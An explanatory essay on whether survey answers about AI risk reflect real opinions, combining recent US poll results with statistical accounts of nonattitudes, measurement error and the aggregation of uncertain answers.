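# Do People Hold Real Opinions About AI Risk? Knowledge, Nonattitudes and the Meaning of Poll Answers

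## What AI risk polls report and why their meaning is disputed

Polling organisations regularly ask the public how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is and what governments should do about it. In the United States, most respondents say they are concerned and support safety requirements. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned, 35% somewhat), while 25% are not so concerned or not concerned at all. A larger majority, 86%, support requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% oppose it. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they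 should slow down.

Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). It usually finds respondents by random digit dialling, in which live interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers (Quinnipiac University Poll, *Methodology*).

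The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) surveyed 2,140 adults over almost the same days, using a different method. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of them think AI is developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

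Many of the people who give these answers know little about the firms, systems and laws in question. They often don't recognise the names of the frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable models. This makes it hard to know what someone who has never heard of Anthropic means when she tells an interviewer that companies like it should meet independent standards. She may hold a real opinion, since people can want slaughterhouses inspected without being able to name a meat packer. Or she may have given an answer that sounded sensible to get through the interview.

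### From a sample to a percentage

A pollster who wants to know what more than 250 million American adults think can afford to ask only a thousand or two. Random selection allows a sample that small to represent the whole population, which the magazine Undark compares to tasting one ladle from a well-stirred pot, however big the pot. But most people who are selected refuse to take part. Douglas Rivers of the polling company YouGov told the magazine that 2% is now a good response rate for a randomised poll.

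One remedy is a probability panel, a standing group of people picked at random from a list covering nearly the whole population and persuaded to take surveys. AP-NORC uses one called AmeriSpeak, whose recruiters contact randomly chosen households by post, email, telephone and home visit. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports that the underlying list covers about 97% of the US household population. Recruiting people this way is slow and expensive. To recruit for its own panel one year, the polling organisation Pew Research Center posted letters to 13,500 addresses and got around 4,000 replies.

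An opt-in panel is much cheaper. Its members sign up to take online surveys, usually for rewards, rather than being selected at random. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* bases the finding in its title on a common questionnaire given in the summer of 2021 to three samples of each type, 29,937 adults in all. *The Accuracy of Measurements* reports a similar ranking from 50 measures of 40 benchmark variables, with probability samples closest to the truth and opt-in samples furthest from it, though it notes some researchers have challenged earlier findings of this sort. Opt-in panels also attract people who answer in bad faith to collect the reward.

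How much this matters for AI is harder to judge, because researchers have no better source on worry about AI to use as a benchmark. They can only compare one poll with another. YouGov (2026), whose panel is opt-in, found at the start of June that 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, one point from AP-NORC's figure in September. That agreement is reassuring about the majority, but the polls differ more on the other answers. Only 1% told YouGov that AI was moving too slowly, compared with 8% for AP-NORC. YouGov's three answers add up to 88% and AP-NORC's to 99%, so roughly one in eight of YouGov's respondents gave none of the three. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two pollsters treat "not sure" differently.

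However pollsters recruit people, the sample doesn't match the population, so they weight the answers to correct for this. Suppose adults under 30 are 20% of the population but only 10% of the sample. The pollster counts each of their answers twice and everyone else's a little less than once. If half of the young and 80% of the rest are worried, the raw figure of 77% becomes 74%. Pollsters usually weight by many traits together. The Harvard Harris Poll (2025), an opt-in survey of 2,000 registered voters, weighted by age, gender, region, race, marital status, household size, income, employment, education, party, ideology and how likely each person was to be online. Weighting assumes that people who answer resemble people with the same traits who don't. If those who agree to talk about AI care more about it than otherwise similar people do, weighting by age and income won't correct the difference.

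The margin of error covers a different problem, the chance variation that comes from drawing a random sample. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a proportion p give some answer, the margin at the usual 95% level is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With n = 1,202, the margin is widest when p is one half, at 2.8 points. Quinnipiac's margin is 3.5 points, most likely because it also allows for the design effect, the loss of precision caused by weighting. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the sample sheet for its May survey, states that the margin of 3.4 points for 1,316 adults includes this effect. A simple random sample of about 780 people would have a margin of 3.5 points.

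The Harvard Harris Poll understated its margin of error. It reported 1.99 points, but even a perfect random sample of 2,000 would have a margin of 2.19 points, and the poll's sample was not random. By contrast, *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters* (Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo, 2026) widened the margin for a YouGov election sample of 1,000 to 3.84 points to account for weighting and design.

Margins of error are also larger for smaller groups. AP-NORC (2026) gives 4.7 points for Republicans and 6.6 for independents. In that poll, 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, but the margin extends just below 50%, so the result doesn't quite establish that a majority of Republicans think so. Among Democrats the figure was 76%, and the difference between the two parties is far too large to be due to chance.

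The margin of error formula estimates how far a sample's answers are likely to stray from the answers the pollster would get by asking everybody the same question. It doesn't measure whether those answers express opinions. If all 1,202 of Quinnipiac's respondents had answered by tossing a coin, the result would have been near 50%, the margin would still have been 3.5 points, and a second poll would very probably have come out close to the first.

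Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the sample had no view about AI and human survival. Two of the four possible answers count as "concerned", so if these people chose at random, about half of them would be counted as concerned. They would supply 20 of the 73 percentage points and the other 60% of the sample would supply 53, which means 88% of people with a view would be concerned. The published figure would then understate concern among people with a view. But if nine in ten of the people without a view chose "concerned" because it sounds responsible, they would supply 36 points, and the share among people with a view would fall to 62%. The published figure and its margin of error would be the same in both cases.

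Lopsided results limit how many respondents could have been purely guessing. Only 9% opposed independent safety standards, so if guessers split evenly between support and opposition, they made up at most 18% of the sample. This result doesn't limit how many respondents would agree to anything with the word "safety" in it. Pollsters know that sampling error isn't the only source of error, and some print a warning with their results. Fox News (2025), for example, notes that question wording and order can also influence results.

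### What counts as an opinion

After almost a century of study, researchers still don't agree on what an opinion is, according to *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The review separates what people believe about a thing from what they feel about it and how they act, and finds that the vast majority of survey questions about AI ask about beliefs.

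An attitude is a lasting evaluation of something that a person holds before anyone asks and would express again. A nonattitude is an answer from someone who holds no view on the question. A nonattitude is a pseudo-opinion when it can be recognized as one, as when someone passes judgment on a law that does not exist. Attitudes and nonattitudes look the same in poll data, since either can be recorded as "somewhat concerned". Researchers know that nobody could have had a prior view of an invented law, but they cannot tell from a single answer whether a respondent already had a view of a real one.

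The definition of an attitude is also fairly strict. A man who had never thought about AI until a pollster called, and who then sincerely found the prospect frightening, has no attitude by this definition, though it would be odd to say that he had told the interviewer nothing.

### Worries, forecasts and judgments on policy

Much of the dispute about AI polls comes from treating all their questions as the same type. Quinnipiac's 73% measures general worry, or AI risk concern, which is expressed worry that AI could cause catastrophe, human extinction or loss of human control. This worry can be real even in people who know little about AI, just as someone can be afraid of flying without understanding lift. But the 73% doesn't show which AI risks worry people more. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous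 AI agents doing the harm.

A forecast is a claim about how likely something is, and it can be wrong in a way that a worry can't. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of poll respondents saw a moderate risk of that outcome. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, has a section on timelines and probabilities. People's forecasts may not match how much they worry. A parent who puts the chance of disaster at 2% may be very concerned, since 2% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake, while another who says 30% may rarely think about it. Few people have practice putting numbers on unprecedented events, so there is more reason to doubt that respondents had a figure like 30% in mind before the interview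 than to doubt that they were afraid.

Judgments on policy range from broad principles to particular bills and companies, and the more specific ones require much more knowledge. Most adults have met the principle that companies should meet independent safety standards in connection with cars, medicines or food. To judge a particular measure, they would also have to know what it contains. On 29 September, two days after Quinnipiac finished interviewing, President Trump announced an agreement under which AI companies would police themselves, with voluntary steps that include safety assessments by third parties. The 86% who want companies to face independent standards might welcome the outside assessors or object that nothing in the agreement is compulsory, so the figure doesn't show whether they would approve of it.

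The same difficulty arises when principles conflict. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% agreed that staying ahead of China is important, and Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how respondents would rank the two. People may also support a principle without trusting whoever would carry it out. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites two British surveys from 2023. In one, 60% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and in the other, 68% had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively. These views are compatible, but either survey alone would give a misleading picture of public opinion.

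Naming a famous person in a poll question makes it easier to answer, but the answers are harder to interpret. AP-NORC found that 31% approved of how Trump is dealing with AI and 67% disapproved, so nearly everyone gave an answer. Many respondents surely have a settled view of Trump, but the answers don't show how many also have a settled view of his AI policy.

### Three accounts of a survey answer

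Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about what happens when people answer questions on subjects they rarely think about. Some argue that many respondents have no opinion and pick an answer more or less at random. Others argue that most respondents have a real and fairly steady opinion, but that vague questions and crude answer scales measure it with a good deal of error. A third view is that people have a mix of thoughts and feelings that favor different answers, and form a judgment on the spot from whichever ones happen to come to mind.

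A man might tell a pollster in March that he is "not so concerned" about AI and human survival, and in September that he is "very concerned". If he has no opinion, his answers and the change between them are meaningless. If he has a steady opinion, it is probably somewhere in the middle, and averaging his answers to several questions would have placed him there both times. If he formed each answer from what came to mind at the time, both were sincere. He might have been thinking in March of the chatbot that helps with his invoices, and in September of the news about AI agents breaking into companies' computers.

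The accounts therefore make different predictions that researchers can test. Researchers can check whether people choose "don't know" when a pollster offers it, as those without an opinion should. They can also check whether a person's answers to related questions are consistent, and whether those answers stay stable over months after allowing for measurement error. If people assemble their answers from different considerations, a change in the preceding question or in the week's news should push many of them in the same direction, whereas random answers should vary with no common direction. New information can give someone who was guessing a first opinion, or give someone who assembles answers one more consideration, but it should change a settled view only if it bears on the reasons for that view.

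Poll totals alone can't show whether individuals hold stable opinions. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had changed little since March. That could happen if nearly everyone had kept the same view, or if a third of the country had switched sides in each direction. Quinnipiac dials new numbers for each poll, so its results can't distinguish between these possibilities, which would require asking the same people again.

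## The view that many answers express no opinion at all

Researchers at the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed the same panel of American adults in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and asked them a set of policy questions each time. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) used their answers to argue that on many public issues, including some that politicians have fought over for years, a large part of the electorate has no opinion.

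On a typical question, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Converse thought about eighteen in twenty members of Congress would have taken the same side twice, though he inferred this from their votes on bills because nobody had asked them the questions repeatedly.

People's answers were far steadier on which party they identified with than on any policy. Among the policies, their answers were steadiest on school desegregation and on fair treatment of Black Americans in jobs and housing, followed closely by whether the government should guarantee work. They were less steady on foreign aid, and least steady on whether the government should leave "things like electric power and housing" to private business.

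Interviewers had made it easy for people to decline. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reproduces their script, which told people they weren't expected to have an opinion on everything. For each statement, interviewers asked whether the respondent had an opinion, and only those who said yes went on to agree or disagree. Many people admitted having none. Converse claimed that many of those who said they had an opinion didn't have one either, and had answered to hide their ignorance or to oblige the interviewer. In a later essay, *Attitudes and Non-Attitudes* (1970), he called such answers non-attitudes.

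### The black-and-white model

Real changes of mind are a poor explanation for the shifting answers. The overall totals hardly moved between interviews, so changes in one direction would have had to cancel out those in the other almost exactly. Also, if everyone's views had drifted in the same way, answers four years apart should have matched much less well than answers two years apart. A correlation of 0.3 over two years would fall to about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 over four. In the panel, the four-year correlations were about as high as the two-year ones.

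Converse found only two simple explanations for this pattern. The first, which he dismissed as nonsensical, was that some people deliberately took the opposite side at each interview, remembering for two years which side they had chosen last. The second was what he called the "black and white" model. It divides respondents into holders, who have a firm opinion and give it every time, and guessers, whose answer each time has nothing to do with their last one. In this model, nobody falls in between or changes their mind. The correlation therefore doesn't fade, because the holders are as firm after four years as after two and the guessers' answers were never linked.

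To see how the model can be tested, suppose a pollster asks 800 people three times whether the government should license the most powerful AI systems. Suppose also that 240 of them hold a stable opinion, half in favour and half against, and the other 560 answer each time as if by tossing a coin.

| Answers in waves 1, 2 and 3 | Holders | Guessers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 120 | 70 | 190 |
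| Yes, yes, no | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Yes, no, yes | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Yes, no, no | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| No, yes, yes | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| No, yes, no | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| No, no, yes | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| No, no, no | 120 | 70 | 190 |

The pollster sees only the totals. Of the 800 people, 520 (65%) took the same side in waves 1 and 2, the same share as on Converse's typical question.

The other 280 people switched sides between waves 1 and 2. Holders never switch, so all 280 must be guessers. Half of them switch again between waves 2 and 3, so the correlation between their wave 2 and wave 3 answers is zero.

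The 520 who didn't switch are 240 holders and 280 guessers who happened to repeat their answer. Between waves 2 and 3, 380 of the 520 give the same answer again and 140 switch. When answers are evenly split between two options, the correlation is the share who stay minus the share who switch, which here is (380 − 140)/520 = 0.46.

The pollster can also estimate the number of guessers without identifying them. Each of the six mixed patterns contains 70 people, so each of the two consistent patterns should also contain about 70 guessers. That means about 140 of the 380 people who gave the same answer three times were guessing.

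Real changes of mind would spoil the result by pushing the correlation among switchers above zero, since someone who sincerely moves from no to yes between the first two waves will probably still say yes in the third. So Converse began with power and housing, where he thought such changes least likely. People who understood the dispute between public and private enterprise had taken sides long before, and little had happened in the late 1950s to move them. Everyone else had little reason to have thought about the question. On race, by contrast, the confrontation over school desegregation in Little Rock could well have changed minds.

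For power and housing, the model predicted a correlation of 0.00 among people who had switched and 0.47 among the rest. Converse found 0.004 and 0.49.

The model fitted the other seven questions less well. In one example Converse gives, it predicted 0.00 and 0.47, but he found 0.07 and 0.35. He doubted that any of these questions would pass a strict statistical test. He attributed the difference to a small "third force" of people who had genuinely changed their minds. That is plausible, but he conceded that many different models can fit the data once they allow for some people changing their minds. The case for widespread guessing on these questions therefore rests largely on their resemblance to the question on power and housing.

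### Were the guessers really guessing?

If people who switched sides on power and housing were guessing, their answers to that question should also have been only weakly related to their other views. Smith checked this with the same panel, using a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1. Among people who hadn't switched, answers on power and housing had an average association of 0.45 in 1956 and 0.41 in 1958 with answers on four other domestic issues. Among switchers the figures were 0.09 and 0.13, which is much lower, though not quite the zero that pure guessing would produce.

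Converse also had to consider whether the questions were bad. He looked at how people answered the standard question about a subject they had brought up unprompted elsewhere in their interviews. Their answers were much steadier, in some cases almost as steady as party identification. The questions seemed to work for people who cared about the subject.

Christopher Achen and other critics still blamed the questions for unsteady answers, and found that educated and politically interested people answered no more steadily than anyone else. Smith repeated the analysis and got the same result, but he points out that interest in politics is a poor guide to whether someone cares about a particular issue. In telephone panels run by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, people who considered an issue important gave steadier answers about it.

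Answers can also look random because a person has conflicting thoughts about a subject and could go either way. Converse considered this explanation for his results and rejected it. It would have required one group to have no doubts about the power and housing question and everyone else to be perfectly torn, with nobody leaning 60 to 40, which he found absurd.

Hill and Kriesi's later study, *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior*, gives the idea more support. They analysed answers from the 669 people who responded in all four waves of a Swiss survey on six measures to reduce car pollution, conducted between December 1993 and autumn 1995. They extended Converse's model with a group of people who change their minds once and stick to the new view. Depending on the question, they estimated that 37 to 58% of people held a steady opinion, 39 to 58% went back and forth, and only 2 to 8% had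 made a lasting change.

A large unstable group appeared again, in another country and on another subject. But on five of the six questions its members clearly favoured one side, which they wouldn't have done if they had been tossing a fair coin. The exception was the question about a large increase in the price of petrol. A companion article, *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability* (Hill, 2001), concludes that ambivalence describes these people better than randomness.

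The tilt alone doesn't quite support that conclusion. By then Converse had explained that people who guess could still favour one answer, as a biased coin does. The lean towards electric cars could come from people with mixed feelings, or from people with no feelings on the matter who find it easier to say yes.

### Bishop's case against taking polls at face value

In *The Illusion of Public Opinion* (2005), the political scientist George Bishop extends the argument from a handful of policy questions to polling in general. He contends that polls create much of what the media report as public opinion. Pollsters ask vague or misleading questions, people who know little about the subject make up answers on the spot, and journalists report the totals as what the country thinks. Bishop had earlier helped run an experiment in which many people took a side on a law that didn't exist.

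Converse defended his questions and thought that many people lacked the information or interest to answer them, whereas Bishop mostly blames pollsters and journalists for answers that express no opinion. In iMediaEthics' *we are poll skeptics not poll cynics*, Bishop and his fellow critic David Moore accept that well-designed polls of properly chosen samples can reveal something useful about what people think. Bishop's argument is a good reason to distrust a headline percentage, but it doesn't rule out that a better poll would find real opinions.

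### What the view implies for AI polls

In Converse's panel, people's answers became less steady as the subject moved further from their own lives. Human extinction caused by AI is very far from everyday experience, since nothing like it has ever happened and judging how likely it is involves technical questions on which experts disagree. Questions about regulating frontier labs concern companies that many respondents can't name. Both subjects are also new to most people. Americans had been arguing about public and private electricity for decades by 1956, and Converse still concluded that most of them had no real view on the issue. AI is in the news far more than it used to be, but few people have to take a position at work or with friends on extinction or licensing rules.

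Converse's question on guaranteed employment produced some of the steadiest answers, and he pointed out that jobs matter to everyone. If that explains the steadiness, people should answer more consistently when asked whether AI threatens their jobs than when asked whether it threatens human survival.

Even on remote subjects, some people have real opinions, and Converse called these people the subject's issue public. The issue public for power and housing was less than 20% of the electorate, and none of the eight he studied was a clear majority. If the issue public for AI and human survival were 20% of adults, it would account for only 20 of the 73 percentage points that Quinnipiac counted as concerned, even if everyone in it were worried. The other 53 points would come from people with no view, about two-thirds of whom would have to have said they were concerned.

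If people answered by flipping a fair coin, they wouldn't produce that result, and they would be even less likely to produce Quinnipiac's lopsided answers on independent safety standards. The view can explain these polls only if people without an opinion lean heavily towards one answer. Smith lists several reasons why they might lean one way, including a habit of saying yes and an attempt to guess the proper answer, both of which would favour safety standards.

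Guessers also look more consistent when they favor one answer. If each of them says "concerned" 80% of the time, 68% will give the same answer in two interviews (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). So finding that two-thirds of people repeated their answer doesn't show whether they had an opinion. The correlation between the two sets of answers is more informative, because it is still zero for guessers as long as they all have the same chance of saying "concerned".

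To test the view properly, researchers would have to ask the same people about AI at least three times. If the view is right, people who switch sides between the first two interviews should answer unpredictably in the third. Answers two years apart should match about as well as answers one year apart. Fear of extinction should be a poor predictor of support for regulation, except among people who follow the subject. The view would be hard to defend if switchers' later answers were clearly correlated, or if people with no interest in AI answered as steadily as people who follow it closely.

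Even when people answer a question consistently, it can be unclear what their opinion is about. Smith imagines a staunch conservative who opposes raising the minimum wage without knowing what it is, because an increase sounds like more government. He would give the same answer every time, but it would reflect his attitude to government. Similarly, someone who distrusts large companies could consistently support rules for frontier labs without having thought about AI.

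Recent news would complicate the test too. Converse chose a question on which little had happened to change anyone's mind, whereas people now hear about new AI systems and accidents all the time. Some will change their minds for good reasons, and they would raise the correlation among switchers even if everyone else were guessing. A fourth interview would help separate the two groups, since people who really changed their minds should mostly stick to their new answer, while guessers should keep switching.

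## The view that answers reflect real opinions measured with error

Converse's case rested largely on the statement about electric power and housing, which asked people to take one position on two industries. A woman who clearly favoured public power stations and private house building could not express both opinions in one answer, so she could sincerely agree in 1956 and disagree in 1958. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed Converse's panel and concluded that vague questions and answer categories caused nearly all the inconsistency.

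### How steady opinions can give unsteady answers

Achen's model treats every answer as the sum of two parts:

answer = true opinion + error

The true opinion is the person's position on, say, a five-point scale. The error is whatever moves the recorded answer away from that position, such as reading the question differently from one interview to the next or wavering between "agree" and "strongly agree". The model assumes that errors average out to zero and that a person's error in one interview is unrelated to their error in the next.

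Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. Suppose true opinions have a variance (the usual measure of spread) of 0.4 and errors have a variance of 0.6. The answers then have a variance of 1.0, and the question's reliability is 0.4. If the pollster asks the same people again two years later and nobody has changed their mind, the two sets of answers will correlate at only 0.4, because they have only the true opinions in common.

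Reliability also depends on how much people disagree. If everyone were equally worried about AI, any differences between their answers would be error, and reliability would be zero however good the question was. This matters for a subject on which 86% of people give the same answer.

Researchers need at least three interviews with the same people to separate errors from changes of mind. In a simple version of the method, reliability is the correlation between the first and second interviews, times the correlation between the second and third, divided by the correlation between the first and third. If all three correlations are 0.4, reliability is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 0.4. Error then explains all of the inconsistency, and nobody's true opinion has moved. If the correlation between the first and third interviews were only 0.16, reliability would be 1 and changes of mind would explain all of the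 inconsistency. In Converse's panel, correlations over four years were as high as those over shorter gaps. He took this as a sign of guessing, but steady opinions measured with poor questions would produce the same pattern.

Even Converse's test of people who switched sides can't separate the two explanations. The 800 people asked three times about licensing AI systems could produce the same totals as before if nobody guessed. Suppose half favour licensing, but the question is so vague that they say yes only 77.4% of the time, and the other half oppose it and say no 77.4% of the time. About 185 supporters (400 × 0.774³) and 5 opponents will say yes in all three interviews, which makes 190. Each of the six mixed patterns will contain 70 people, and the correlation among switchers will again be zero. If each person's lean stays the same and the errors are independent, Converse's result for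 a yes-or-no question is compatible with people leaning 60 to 40, which he thought it ruled out.

The explanations do differ on who should give unsteady answers. Guessing should be most common among people who know and care least about politics, whereas badly worded questions should make everyone's answers less steady. Achen estimated the size of each respondent's errors and found that those of educated and interested people were no smaller. The estimates were rough, but he judged their link to personal characteristics so weak that even a large upward correction wouldn't have changed his conclusion.

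Achen also checked his assumption that errors average out to zero. This can't hold at the ends of the scale, because someone whose true opinion is "strongly agree" can only err in one direction. He reran the analysis with three answer categories instead of five, which should have made the problem worse, and got almost identical results.

### Correcting for unreliable questions

Error also makes related opinions look unrelated. If researchers know how reliable two questions are, they can estimate how closely the opinions behind them are related:

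true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first question × reliability of the second)

Suppose that answers about human extinction and answers about licensing AI labs correlate at 0.30, and that the questions have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. To correct for measurement error, we divide 0.30 by the square root of 0.4 × 0.5, which is about 0.45. This raises the correlation from a weak 0.30 to a strong 0.67.

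Achen's highest corrected correlations were between two questions on civil rights and between questions on foreign aid and isolationism. In each pair, someone with consistent views had to agree with one statement and disagree with the other, so a habit of agreeing with statements can't explain the correlations.

The correction can be badly wrong when errors are related. If some people say yes to every proposal about AI, their answers raise the observed correlation, and the correction magnifies that increase. Underestimating reliability also inflates the result. With an observed correlation of 0.50, the same two questions would give a corrected figure of 1.12, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

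### Asking more questions

Researchers can also reduce error by asking several questions about the same thing and averaging the answers, because random errors tend to cancel out. If each question has a reliability of r and the errors are independent, the average of k questions has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). At r = 0.4, four questions give a reliability of 0.73 and ten give 0.87.

Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder applied this idea to political surveys in *The Strength of Issues* (2008). They combined each panel member's answers to many questions in a broad area, such as economic policy, into one score and checked how stable that score was over time. They concluded that most people have stable opinions in these broad areas. The scores of politically knowledgeable people were only a little more stable than everyone else's, with correlations 0.15 higher on average.

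Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, reproduced the gain using an American panel interviewed in 1972 and 1976. People's answers to a single economic question correlated at 0.43 on average between the two interviews. Combining four questions, on taxing the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities, raised the correlation to 0.61. They note that a scale of 25 questions is about as stable as party identification, which usually correlates at 0.75 to 0.85.

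A single question about AI and human survival is therefore a poor way to identify who is worried. If someone's answer changes between polls, or hardly predicts their view on licensing, the question may be measuring a real opinion badly. Averaging answers to four or five questions about the same worry would work much better. But averaging answers about extinction, job losses and chatbots might produce a stable score that mostly reflects how people feel about new technology.

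Freeder and colleagues think the averaging argument proves less than it seems to, because averaging removes random variation from any source, whether a confusing question or a respondent who wavers or makes up an answer. To tell these sources apart, they checked whether respondents knew which party or candidate was further to the left on each issue. Across six panels in the United States and Britain, scores on four-question scales correlated over time at 0.82 among people who got all four right and 0.34 among people who got none right, so averaging had not made the second group's opinions steady.

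The same person also gave more stable answers on issues where they knew the parties' positions than on issues where they didn't, so differences in how much attention people pay to surveys can't fully explain the result. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. These findings are the best evidence against Achen's claim that nearly all the inconsistency comes from the questions, and they suggest that he found no difference between groups because he looked at the wrong kind of knowledge.

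The public has had little time to learn where the parties stand on AI, which is a reason to expect unstable answers. But people who couldn't say where the parties stood still had moderately stable views on abortion and on busing pupils to desegregate schools, and fear of AI could be similarly stable.

### Adding up uncertain answers

The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argue in *The Rational Public* (1992) that a poll can show what the public thinks without showing what each person thinks. If the errors in people's answers are random, they offset each other when the answers are combined, as do passing changes of mind. The combined result can then be meaningful even if Converse was right about many of the individuals.

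An earlier paper, *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988), presents some of their evidence. They collected 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked more than once since 1935. On 58% of them, opinion changed by less than 6 percentage points. Of the 173 questions asked often enough to reveal rapid swings back and forth, only 18% showed them.

People who guess could also produce stable totals, so better evidence of real opinions is that the totals changed for understandable reasons. For example, fewer Americans wanted to spend money on the space programme during recessions, and people answering at random wouldn't respond to a recession. But these shifts could have come from a small part of the public. Nearly half the changes were smaller than 10 points, and if only 40% of people had a view and a fifth of them changed sides in the same direction,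 the total would move by 8 points.

A simple formula shows when the total can be trusted. Let b be the share of respondents without a view and q the share of them who say yes. Let p be the share who say yes among people with a view. Then:

observed = (1 − b)p + bq

Suppose 60% of respondents have no view and split evenly, while 70% of those with a view say yes. The poll will show 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50% = 58% saying yes, which makes the majority among people with a view look much smaller than it is. A poll would also show 58% if everyone had a view, 70% were in favour, and a vague question led three in ten people on each side to give the opposite answer. We therefore can't tell from the total whether Converse or Achen is right.

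Now suppose that 70% of the people without a view say yes, perhaps because the proposal sounds sensible, while only 30% of those with a view do. The poll will show 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 70% = 54% in favour, even though most people with a view oppose the proposal. With 60% of the sample lacking a view, and 30% of the others still saying yes, the poll will show a majority in favour whenever more than about 63% of those without a view say yes.

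The poll misstates opinion among people with a view by b(q − p), where b is the share of respondents without a view, q is the share of those respondents who choose a given answer, and p is the share of people with a view who choose it. Even if 60% of respondents have no view, the error is zero when they split the same way as everyone else. Guesses that divide evenly move the percentage toward 50% but don't change which side has the majority. The poll can show the wrong majority only if the guesses lean the other way.

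Economists call this the miracle of aggregation. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan gives the example of an election in which 99% of voters choose at random between two candidates. Each candidate gets about 49.5% of the total vote from them, so the informed 1% decide the result. Aggregation is less useful to a pollster, because if all of the informed 1% favoured a proposal, the expected result would be 50.5%, which a sample of 1,202 couldn't distinguish from an even split.

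### When errors lean the same way

Caplan rejects the miracle of aggregation, arguing that the public's mistakes about economics mostly run in one direction. For example, he says far more people overestimate the benefits of trade barriers than underestimate them. In a later article, *Majorities Against Utility* (Caplan, 2008), he concludes that voters' errors tend to compound each other.

Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000) found a similar pattern on welfare in *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, which surveyed 1,160 Illinois residents. Some of the residents took a multiple-choice quiz on six basic facts about welfare. Only 3% got more than half right, and 90% were wrong about welfare's share of the federal budget. On most questions, a sizeable majority made mistakes that made welfare look bad, such as overestimating how much money families received.

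These people were misinformed, which is different from having no view. Someone who opposes welfare because she thinks it takes a tenth of the budget has a real opinion based on a false belief. Her mistake affects p in the formula, while a guesser's habits affect q. If alarming films and headlines have convinced many people that AI is more dangerous than it is, a poll may still measure their fear correctly.

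Agreement bias, the tendency to say yes whatever the proposal, affects q, but pollsters can correct for it. In the example of the false majority, the pollster could ask half the sample whether AI companies should have to meet safety standards and the other half whether they should be free to ignore them. If 70% of people without a view say yes to each question, the first version will show 54% in favour of standards and the second only 30%. The average is 42%, which correctly puts supporters in the minority. This won't help if people without a view are reacting to the word "safety" instead of tending to say yes.

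Another problem is that some kinds of people are much better informed than others, as Scott Althaus points out in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). Even if the guesses cancel perfectly, the result reflects only the people who have opinions, and they may not want the same things as everyone else. In an earlier article, *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus, 1998), he used simulations of informed opinion to argue that polls often misrepresent the public for this reason. He also notes that Page and Shapiro, following the logic of aggregation, expected opinion on how many nuclear missiles deterrence requires to be as sensible as opinion on school prayer. The risk of human extinction from AI is a question much more like the one about missiles than the one about school prayer.

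Page and Shapiro reply that people can form reasonable opinions without knowing the details, by combining their own values with cues from leaders and groups they trust. They also appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns questions with a right answer. If 1,001 people judge independently and each has a 52% chance of being right, the majority has about a 90% chance of being right. But if each has a 48% chance, the majority will be wrong about 90% of the time. The theorem also assumes independent judgments, and people who follow the same trusted leaders judge less independently. Page and Shapiro worry about systematic slants in the news, though they blame the information people receive more than the people.

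Changes over time are easier to defend than single results. If b and q stay the same between two polls, the observed change is (1 − b) times the change among people with a view, so the poll shows the right direction but understates the size. But frightening news could also change q. After a month of stories about AI agents breaking into companies, more people might say they are concerned either because they have thought about the danger or because they now know which answer sounds sensible.

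## The view that answers are assembled from whatever comes to mind

Converse and Achen disagreed about how many people have opinions, but both assumed that someone with an opinion on an issue has only one. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, the political scientists Zaller and Feldman (1992) dropped that assumption and proposed the third account, in which people assemble an answer from conflicting thoughts.

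One of their respondents, a teacher, told an interviewer in May 1987 that the government should spend more on services because the country's schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted to cut spending because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. Neither answer sounds like a guess. Achen could blame the question for covering both schools and bureaucracy, but almost any policy question covers several things at once.

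### Three assumptions and an example

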